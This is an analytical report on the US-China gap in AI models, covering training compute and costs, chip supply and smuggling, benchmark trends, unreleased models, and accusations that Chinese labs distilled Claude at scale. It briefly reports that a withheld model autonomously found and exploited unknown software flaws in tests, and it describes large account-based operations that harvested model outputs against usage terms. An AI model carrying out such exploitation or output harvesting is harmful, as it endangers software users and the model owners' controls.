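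6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 55 days, or 2.66 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the H800's top speed at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the cluster could have done at most 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the training run is 23 percent of this maximum. If DeepSeek had hidden most of its chip-hours, the percentage would be implausibly high. It is rather low, and Epoch AI wonders why the run took so many chip-hours.

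The likely reason is traffic between chips. V3's experts are spread across different chips, so data has to move between them constantly, and the H800 has slower links than the H100 it derives from. Epoch AI calculates that one part of this traffic could have taken 11 days, and that all of it could have taken longer than the whole training run. DeepSeek got around this by sending data while the chips were calculating and by keeping experts that tend to work together close to each other.

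### What the $5.6 million covers

V3's main training took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching it to handle long documents took another 119,000, and the final adjustments took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get a cost of $5.576 million.

The same paragraph of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* warns that this figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had been buying for years. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. The Washington think tank CSIS cites that estimate in its report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China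 AI Race*. If the estimate is right, V3's training used about 4 percent of those chips for two months. The $1.63 billion is compatible with the $5.6 million, which covers only the computing time for V3's final training.

Press reports often compare the $5.6 million with a figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in 2023. He said that training foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. It isn't clear which costs he was counting, so the ratio between the two numbers means little.

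### From V3 to R1

R1 is V3 with additional training in reasoning. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer, usually in mathematics or coding, and writes 16 solutions. A program marks them, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that scored above the group's average. An early version called R1-Zero, trained only this way and without being shown how to reason, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added readable examples and further rounds of training.

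This training was cheap. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, and R1 took about 80 more hours on the same chips. Preparing examples brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 per chip-hour. That total appears to exclude DeepSeek's earlier work trying the method on a smaller model with older chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly adds the $294,000 to the roughly $6 million for V3, though some headlines gave it as the whole cost of R1.

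DeepSeek published the $294,000 figure later in 2025, after Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million in January. Epoch AI assumed from DeepSeek's earlier work that the model generated 65,536 solutions per training step, but the actual number was 512. Over all of R1-Zero's training, the model generated about a hundredth as many solutions as Epoch AI assumed. The cost was still almost a third of the guess, so the chips probably did much less useful work per hour than they had for V3. The "6 × parameters × tokens" formula doesn't cover this kind of training, and outsiders can rarely see how many solutions a model generated. Compute estimates are therefore less certain for newer models, which get much more of this training.

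### How people read the release

R1 came out on 20 January 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value in one day. R1's price of $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1, added to the shock. Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

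CSIS rejects some commentators' claim that the results were Chinese propaganda, because researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of them. The day after R1's release, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* accepted the model as a true replication of o1.

CSIS sees some merit in another popular reading of DeepSeek's models, that US export controls had failed, but none in the accompanying claim that nobody needed huge numbers of advanced chips. In October 2022 the US banned sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept nearly all of the H100's processing power but had slower links. Nvidia could legally sell it to China until October 2023, and its sales there over that year exceeded $9 billion, though not all of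 that was for AI chips. V3 therefore shows what a skilled team could do with chips close to the best in the world, but gives little evidence of what the same team could do with Chinese chips.

Cheaper training gives companies a reason to train better models rather than spend less on chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument at the time, and American spending on chips has since risen greatly.

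R1 was also further behind than the headlines suggested. It scores 139.3 on the end-of-2025 edition of Epoch AI's capability index, almost exactly halfway between o1-mini (136.4) and o1 (142.3). OpenAI had released o1-mini four months before R1 and the full o1 about six weeks before. Interpolating between them puts R1 about three months behind, although the margins of error are wide enough that it could have been level with o1. OpenAI had already announced o3, which no Chinese model passed until January 2026.

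### Compute as a measure of ability

If training compute were a good stand-in for ability, models trained with more compute should score higher. The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates for ten models, with ECI scores from the same edition.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (US) | July 2024 | 1.2 | 115.2 |
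| Llama 3.1 70B (US) | July 2024 | 7.9 | 125.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (US) | July 2024 | 38 | 127.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | December 2024 | 3.4 | 136.5 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| GPT-4.5 (US) | February 2025 | 380 | 137.2 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 15 (speculative) | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

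Training compute and ECI scores are almost unrelated when the models come from different developers. V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth as much compute and scored nearly 11 points higher. (Epoch AI gives the same score to V3's original version and its March 2025 update, so the original may have been slightly weaker than its score suggests.) Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about a hundred times as much compute as V3 and scored only two points more. Qwen3-Max used less compute than GPT-4, which is two and a half years older, but scored almost 20 points higher.

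The three Llama models show that compute still matters. Meta released them on the same day and built them in much the same way, and their scores rise with compute, though by less at the second step. The middle model used 6.6 times the compute of the smallest and scored ten points higher, while the largest used 4.8 times the compute of the middle one and scored less than three points higher.

Compute therefore predicts ability reasonably well for models built with the same methods at around the same time, and badly otherwise. It is also hard to use for measuring the US-China gap, because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for most of the leading closed American models of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their developers don't publish the sizes of their models or training data.

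### Why a follower needs less compute

Algorithmic progress, which comes from better designs, data and training methods, lets developers get the same ability from fewer operations. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that it reduces the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year.

At that rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen about sevenfold in 21 months, to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If V3 had only matched GPT-4, its efficiency would have been close to the trend, which supports CSIS's view that the surprising thing about V3 was its country of origin. But the trend doesn't explain V3's 11-point lead over GPT-4. DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient, or progress may have been faster than threefold a year. V3 also learned from the outputs of an early R1-type model, which improved its reasoning.

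A follower benefits from this trend just by being later. At a threefold improvement a year, a company seven months behind needs only about half the compute the leader used. It also knows which ideas work. DeepSeek could see from o1-preview that training models to reason at length worked, which OpenAI had to discover for itself. A follower can also train on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation.

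Chinese companies have made a lot of progress this way. Kimi K2 Thinking, released 11 months after V3, scored almost nine points higher with only about a quarter more training compute.

### Who has the chips

Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same top speed. By this measure the United States is far ahead, but estimates of China's share depend on what they include:

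- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. This excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Five American companies owned about 71 percent, and Google alone had about a quarter.
- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records. It finds that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself.
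- AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimates that export controls make computing power 60 percent more expensive for them. Together these figures imply that American companies bought a little over six times as much.

Chinese figures are less reliable than American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters through July 2025 as a lower bound because much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden.

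#### Huawei and Nvidia

China's leading designer of AI chips is Huawei. Epoch AI compares its expected output for 2026 with Nvidia's.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Top speed of a leading chip, in 4-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ operations per second) | 2 | 13.5 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent on the estimate most favourable to Huawei. The gap in performance per dollar is smaller. A leading Nvidia chip offers about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, but may have no advantage in memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth often matters more for serving users than for training.

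Huawei can't easily make more AI chips because they need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor), and Chinese factories make little of it. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Export controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so its factories can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

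Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910C, which uses more electricity and makes the engineering harder. Huawei's software is also a problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described Chinese chip software in 2025 as buggy and badly documented, and predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for training whenever they could get them.

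The largest sites show the same imbalance. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

#### Licensed sales, smuggling and rental

China also gets foreign chips, and the rules for selling them have changed repeatedly. After the H800 ban, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before Washington began requiring an export licence in April 2025. Washington relented in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the H200, a much better chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million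 H200s would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates, one based on cases of chips going missing outside China and the other on the number of dealers selling them inside China. Both depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

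Publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts haven't ruled on most of them. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also found a pattern of diversion in six months of government records and believes the true volume is higher than its count.

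If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power. Together with legal and domestically made chips, they bring China's total to roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 8 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Across the range of smuggling estimates, China's share of world supply would be about 7 to 13 percent.

None of this includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow. There seems to be no good public estimate of how much they rent, so the share of computing power that Chinese developers can use may be noticeably higher than the share inside China.

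### Why the gap between models hasn't widened to match

The average gap between US and Chinese models on the ECI was seven months in 2023 to 2025 and about six in the first eight months of 2026, even though China's share of computing power declined up to the end of 2025 and Huawei is far behind Nvidia. Anthropic, which favours export controls, likewise says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

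Part of the puzzle disappears when one works out how large a gap to expect. The growth figures that CSIS cites are 4.6-fold a year for computing resources and threefold for algorithmic progress, or 13.8-fold for the two combined. Suppose both countries improve at this pace with equally good methods, but the leader always has *R* times as much computing power. Then

gap in years = ln *R* / ln 13.8.

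A fivefold American advantage in computing power gives a gap of about seven months, and a sevenfold advantage, close to the ratio of 72 to 10 percent, gives nine. Doubling the advantage adds only about three months. Since the ECI estimate is uncertain by a couple of months either way, the advantage could grow considerably before the change was detectable in the scores.

This crude calculation fails for single models. V3 used a hundredth of Grok 3's compute, which should have put it almost two years behind. The calculation works better for countries, perhaps because a country's total compute supports many experiments and attempts, while any single training run can be wasteful. It also implies that the gap should stay constant if the compute ratio does, and the AI Futures Project expects the gap to stay about the same size, at three to six months.

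The observed gap is still a little smaller than the formula suggests. Analysts offer several reasons, which lead to different predictions.

**Delay.** New chips don't affect benchmarks until a company has installed them, experimented with them and trained a model, and it can use old chips for years. DeepSeek released V3 14 months after the US banned exports of the H800 to China. If delay is the main reason, the gap should start to widen as the chips that American companies bought in 2025 and 2026 come into use and Huawei runs out of foreign memory. If the ratio between the countries' total computing power ever reached 25 to 1, roughly the ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's current output, the formula would give a gap of about 15 months. Large sales of the H200, or more smuggling and rental, would prevent this. If none of these happens and the gap is still about six months at the end of 2027,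 that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

**Efficiency.** A shortage of chips may have forced Chinese companies to use them more efficiently, and DeepSeek's methods for coping with the H800's slow links are consistent with this. If so, the gap should stay small for as long as new methods keep spreading. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, which weakens this explanation. CSIS reports that American companies were soon adapting them, and American companies keep many of their own methods secret. In January 2025 Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. Efficiency gains explain why Chinese companies can follow so cheaply, but they don't explain why the gap would be smaller than before.

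National totals include many chips that never train a leading model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most computing power probably goes to other users, and that even the top companies need much of theirs for experiments and for serving customers. On this view, China's shortage should mainly limit how many people and businesses its models can serve. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. RAND and ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* both argue that America's real advantage is in using AI widely, and that it would keep this advantage even if Chinese models were briefly equal. If this explanation is right, the gap should also widen later, because Epoch AI expects the top American companies to take a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years.

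The last reason seems the strongest for the period up to 2026, because it explains both the small gap in models and the large gap in revenue. It also fits how Chinese models have kept following the frontier closely without taking the lead. A company short of chips can still do the few good training runs needed to copy a known method, but it has to give up the many experiments needed to find a new one.

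Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, has suggested that the gap may be widening. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang points out that benchmarks cover only public models, and that American companies have many unreleased ones.

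## Unreleased models, copied outputs and insiders' estimates

Tang is right in at least one case. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, three and a half months before ordinary customers could use a model of similar ability. Public scores also can't show how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from training on American models' answers. Company insiders know more about both, but most have an interest in the gap looking either large or small.

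### Models that the public can't use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says the company held the model back from public release because, in tests, it found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, who use it to protect important software. Rankings of public models therefore leave it out. RANE's *China Moonshot's K3 matches capabilities of advanced U.S. AI models* (2026) notes this omission in the rankings that put Kimi K3 near the top in July.

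The size of the gap depends on which of three dates analysts count from. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, the company announced it on 7 April, and the public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 has an ECI of 160, and scaling01 estimates 161 for Mythos Preview. scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will reach the same level on 7 March 2027. If so, the gap will be 12.4 months from internal use, 11 months from the announcement or 8.9 months from the public release.

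Internal dates are best for comparing research and release dates for comparing products, and it is a mistake to mix them. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, written after Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, puts the gap at under two months without Mythos Preview and about six months with it, counting from February. The larger figure depends on guesses about when a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview and how long its developer will have had it by then.

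Unreleased models added fairly little to the American lead on the ECI. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best public model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 points, 2.4 fewer than Mythos Preview. That gap is about two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

An unreleased model can also help its developer build the next one. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (8 December 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judged such gains not yet decisive, but said they could widen the gap within a few years even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same.

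### Government limits on releases

Since June 2026, the US government has influenced release dates too. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's initial release at the government's request. An executive order that month called for a voluntary system giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

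Delays like these make the American lead look smaller than it is, unless Chinese companies wait equally long before releasing their models. Withdrawals also make the dates ambiguous. Claude Fable 5 had been out for three days on 12 June, so it was presumably one of the two models. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 was first released but only 15 days after Fable 5 became available again.

In July, scaling01 suspected that legal uncertainty was making American companies hold back their best models, and argued that nobody would be talking about China catching up if Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were already out. Both were out by late October, and the argument was only partly right. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched only 52 days after Fable 5.1, the model ranked just above it on the Artificial Analysis index. But Huxiu reports that the best American score on that index then rose by seven points in a little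 over a month while the best Chinese score rose by one, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18.

### Whether Chinese developers hold models back

There is little evidence about unreleased models. According to a guess in the forum post, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 at most a couple of weeks after finishing it. scaling01 thinks that American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could add another month to the real gap. On the other hand, Moonshot AI weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publishing the weights, so it may well have a stronger version than the one outsiders can download.

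Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases. If other Chinese companies do the same, the gap will become harder to measure. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, which keeps held-out tasks secret, and they can see its size, which they need to estimate its training compute. To test a closed Chinese model, CAISI would have to send its held-out tasks to the developer's servers. Comparisons of open and closed models would also stop being a good substitute for comparisons of the two countries.

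### The forecast for Mythos Preview's level

The 11-month forecast by scaling01 extends a trend line through the ECI scores of the best Chinese models until it reaches 161. The 90 percent range is 8.7 to 14.4 months.

The target of 161 is uncertain. Epoch AI has no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index. That version relies mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, warns that scores from it aren't directly comparable with the public ones. scaling01 gives an interval of 158 to 166 for the converted score, but the forecast's range doesn't account for that uncertainty.

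This matters because the Chinese line rises slowly. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 was exactly on the line. To reach 161 by March, the line must rise by about 8.5 points a year. At that pace, a Chinese model would need just under seven months from the announcement to reach 158, but 18 months to reach 166.

scaling01 finds that Moonshot AI has improved by 13.8 points a year and Z.ai by 16.2, both faster than the national trend. The companies' trend lines reach 161 on 23 and 31 December 2026, less than nine months after the announcement. These projections may be too optimistic, since scaling01 picked the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, whose pace could reflect luck.

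Evidence since July suggests that 11 months is too long:

- Epoch AI gave Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, which is 1.8 points above the line, or about two and a half months ahead of schedule.
- Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, six and a half months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.
- In UK AISI's simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June.

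A gap of roughly seven to nine months now seems more likely than 11, but the forecast is still uncertain because Epoch AI's September scores don't include Kimi K3.1 Pro and Chinese models tend to look better on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI.

### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to every possible next word. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities in a closed model, so they train their own model on its written answers instead.

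*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four uses for a teacher model. The teacher can write new training examples, show its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing data, or mark the student model's attempts at a problem. Marking is valuable when no simple program can do it. For example, a program can check the answer to a sum, but only a capable model can judge whether rewritten software still has all its original features.

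Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about Chinese companies that use American models in ways the owners forbid. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

### The accusations and the Chinese replies

In a letter to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work (Bloomberg report in Taipei Times, 2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures for three companies. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation in a memo quoted by Asia Times. Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a letter to senators (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). Anthropic's latest report,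 from September, gives larger numbers, according to ClawBeat's summary, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Exchanges with the model | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | No figure | No figure |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for all three companies |
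| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | As above |
| 23 April | White House | Foreign groups, mainly in China | No figure | Tens of thousands |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| September | Anthropic | Seven Chinese developers | 151 million in one Alibaba operation | No figure |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and other data about the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check these claims, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, so the accusations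 probably have some basis. It is less clear how much of the traffic went into training. Some of the operations in the September report passed customers' requests on to Claude, so part of the traffic may only have served those customers.

Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives the fullest Chinese reply. It calls distillation a standard method and accuses American companies of double standards, citing the coding company Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 to build its Composer 2 model and Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. It also argues that copying answers can't produce new model designs, such as DeepSeek's more efficient ways of handling long texts. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run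 Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba hadn't answered the newspaper's request for comment.

The Cursor comparison is weak, because Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use. The argument about model designs is stronger. It shows that distillation can't explain everything Chinese companies have achieved, though they may still have used it.

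### How much progress distillation explains

Some of the operations collected enough text to matter. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million would contain about 1.4 to 3.8 trillion. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. DeepSeek, the company Americans most often associate with distillation, had by far the smallest of the three operations in the February report, though it also used Claude to mark its models' work, which takes fewer tokens.

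Measuring the effect of the copied data directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without that data. As CNAS explains, outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would cost. They have to rely on indirect evidence.

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation makes a company's computing power several times more effective. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. But distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so it probably accounts for less than the full sixfold reduction.

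Epoch AI describes many Chinese developers as having about a tenth of the computing power of the leading American companies. The formula relating computing power to the gap implies that, with equally good methods, they would be roughly ten or 11 months behind. The observed gap on the ECI is about six months. Distillation could account for the entire difference if it made Chinese computing power a little under three times as effective, but so could other factors, such as the modest share of computing power that goes into training leading models.

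Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to Moonshot AI doing the ordinary work of model building well on a large scale, with at most a small contribution from distillation. thezvi considers distillation part of the explanation, though a model of Kimi K3's size might have performed about as well without it.

Hacking ability offers a partial test of how much Chinese models rely on distillation. American companies' safeguards block many requests for help with hacking, so distillation should transfer less of that ability. scaling01 argues that Chinese models should therefore be unusually weak at hacking, and points out that GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 in UK AISI's simulated network, while its published coding scores were close to those of Opus 4.8. The wider evidence doesn't support this very well, since the gap in hacking is about as long as the gap in general capability.

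### Benchmark scores and general ability

Kratsios's memo makes the narrower claim that distilled models appear to perform comparably to the originals on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) adds that Kratsios believes these models lack the originals' full capabilities.

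DeepSeek's experiments show that a distilled model can look better on one test than on another. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compared their scores.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 |

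The smallest student model achieves 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME, which has harder problems. Judged by MATH alone, it would seem to have nearly caught up. Its small size partly explains the difference, and the largest student retains most of R1's ability on all three tests.

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini both did well on familiar benchmarks and poorly on PortBench, which fits this pattern. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, so distillation could be the common cause. Alternatively, cheap models may generally struggle with long tasks. CNAS is similarly cautious about why Chinese models are strong in science and coding but weak in abstract reasoning. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would spending scarce computing power on skills that customers pay for.

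Overall, distillation probably does raise benchmark scores more than general ability, but nobody has measured by how much.

### If American companies cut off access

The same formula suggests that if Chinese companies lost all access to American models, the gap would eventually grow by about three months if distillation doubles what they get from their computing power, or five months if it triples it. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months, which is in line with the lower figure. However, it attributes that gap to export controls and chip problems as well as a crackdown on distillation.

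The change would be slow because companies could keep using the data they already have, and CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, others can learn it from that developer's model. CNAS also thinks China has few suppliers of expert-written training data, so replacing American outputs would take money and time. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects a smaller effect and predicts that changes in access won't decide the balance of capabilities.

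Recent Chinese models can't settle this disagreement, because nobody has cut off access yet. The largest operation in Anthropic's September report was about nine times the size of all three in its February report combined. Keeping a model unreleased is a more reliable defence, since people can't copy answers from a model they can't use. It would also make the gap harder to see, because the best American models would be missing from public rankings.

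### What insiders say

Reuters reported the statements by Lee and Sacks in the table below, and Hassabis made his to CNBC. The other statements come from sources already discussed.

| Date | Speaker | View of the gap | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI | About three months in some core technologies, down from six to nine | Sells Chinese AI |
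| June 2025 | David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | Three to six months | Favoured wider exports of American chips |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | A matter of months | Competes with Chinese developers |
| By April 2026 | Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai | May be widening | Z.ai needs more computing power |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, on its V4 models | Three to six months | Wants customers for V4 |
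| April 2026 | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Distilled models match American ones only on some benchmarks | Was announcing a crackdown |
| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | Two to three months | Works in Chinese AI research |

A speaker's nationality is a poor guide to whether they will describe the gap as small or large, because people on both sides have reasons to do either. Chinese companies want customers and investors, so they benefit if the gap looks small, and American executives and officials can use a close rival to argue for government support or lighter regulation. But a Chinese researcher may exaggerate the gap to get more chips, and an American official may do so to show that export controls work.

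DeepSeek's statement deserves more weight than most, since companies rarely volunteer that their new product is behind, but its range is below CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro. Lambert, who follows open models closely, has given a much longer range than any speaker in the table. He writes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones. He believes closed models have useful qualities that benchmarks miss, which may explain part of the difference.

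Insiders mostly know about their own company's unreleased models, so Tang can't see the American models he worries about any better than other outsiders can. When Epoch AI quoted his remark in April 2026, its own index, the ECI, showed no clear widening of the gap, which then seems to have narrowed slightly by September. Newer evidence fits his view better. Huxiu reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index grew from four points in January to 18 in December. Much of that growth may be due to a new version of the index, which gives private questions 60 percent of the weight and complex agent tasks 55 percent (the two categories overlap). The rise from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month is harder to dismiss, but it mainly reflects new American releases, which hardly change the backward-looking gap.

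## How the size of a lead affects bargaining, in theory

A government that expects to win the AI race will want more in return for slowing down than one that expects to lose, so estimates of the gap can affect diplomacy even when they are wrong. The standard theory, which comes from the study of war, implies that the size of a lead mainly determines who gets the better terms. Disagreement about the lead, or an expectation that it will soon change, can make a deal impossible.

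### Why a deal usually exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments ever go to war, given that war is costly and both sides know this in advance. Whatever the outcome, both would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting.

In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can choose war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives them more than that. The set of such splits is the bargaining range. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*_A and *c*_B as fractions of the prize, the range covers every deal that gives A a share between

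*p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B.

The width of the range is the sum of the two costs. Making A stronger moves the range in A's favour but doesn't narrow it, unless one end passes 0 or 1.

This result depends on three assumptions: a true probability of victory exists even if neither side knows it, neither side enjoys gambling, and the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks the last one usually holds, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another.

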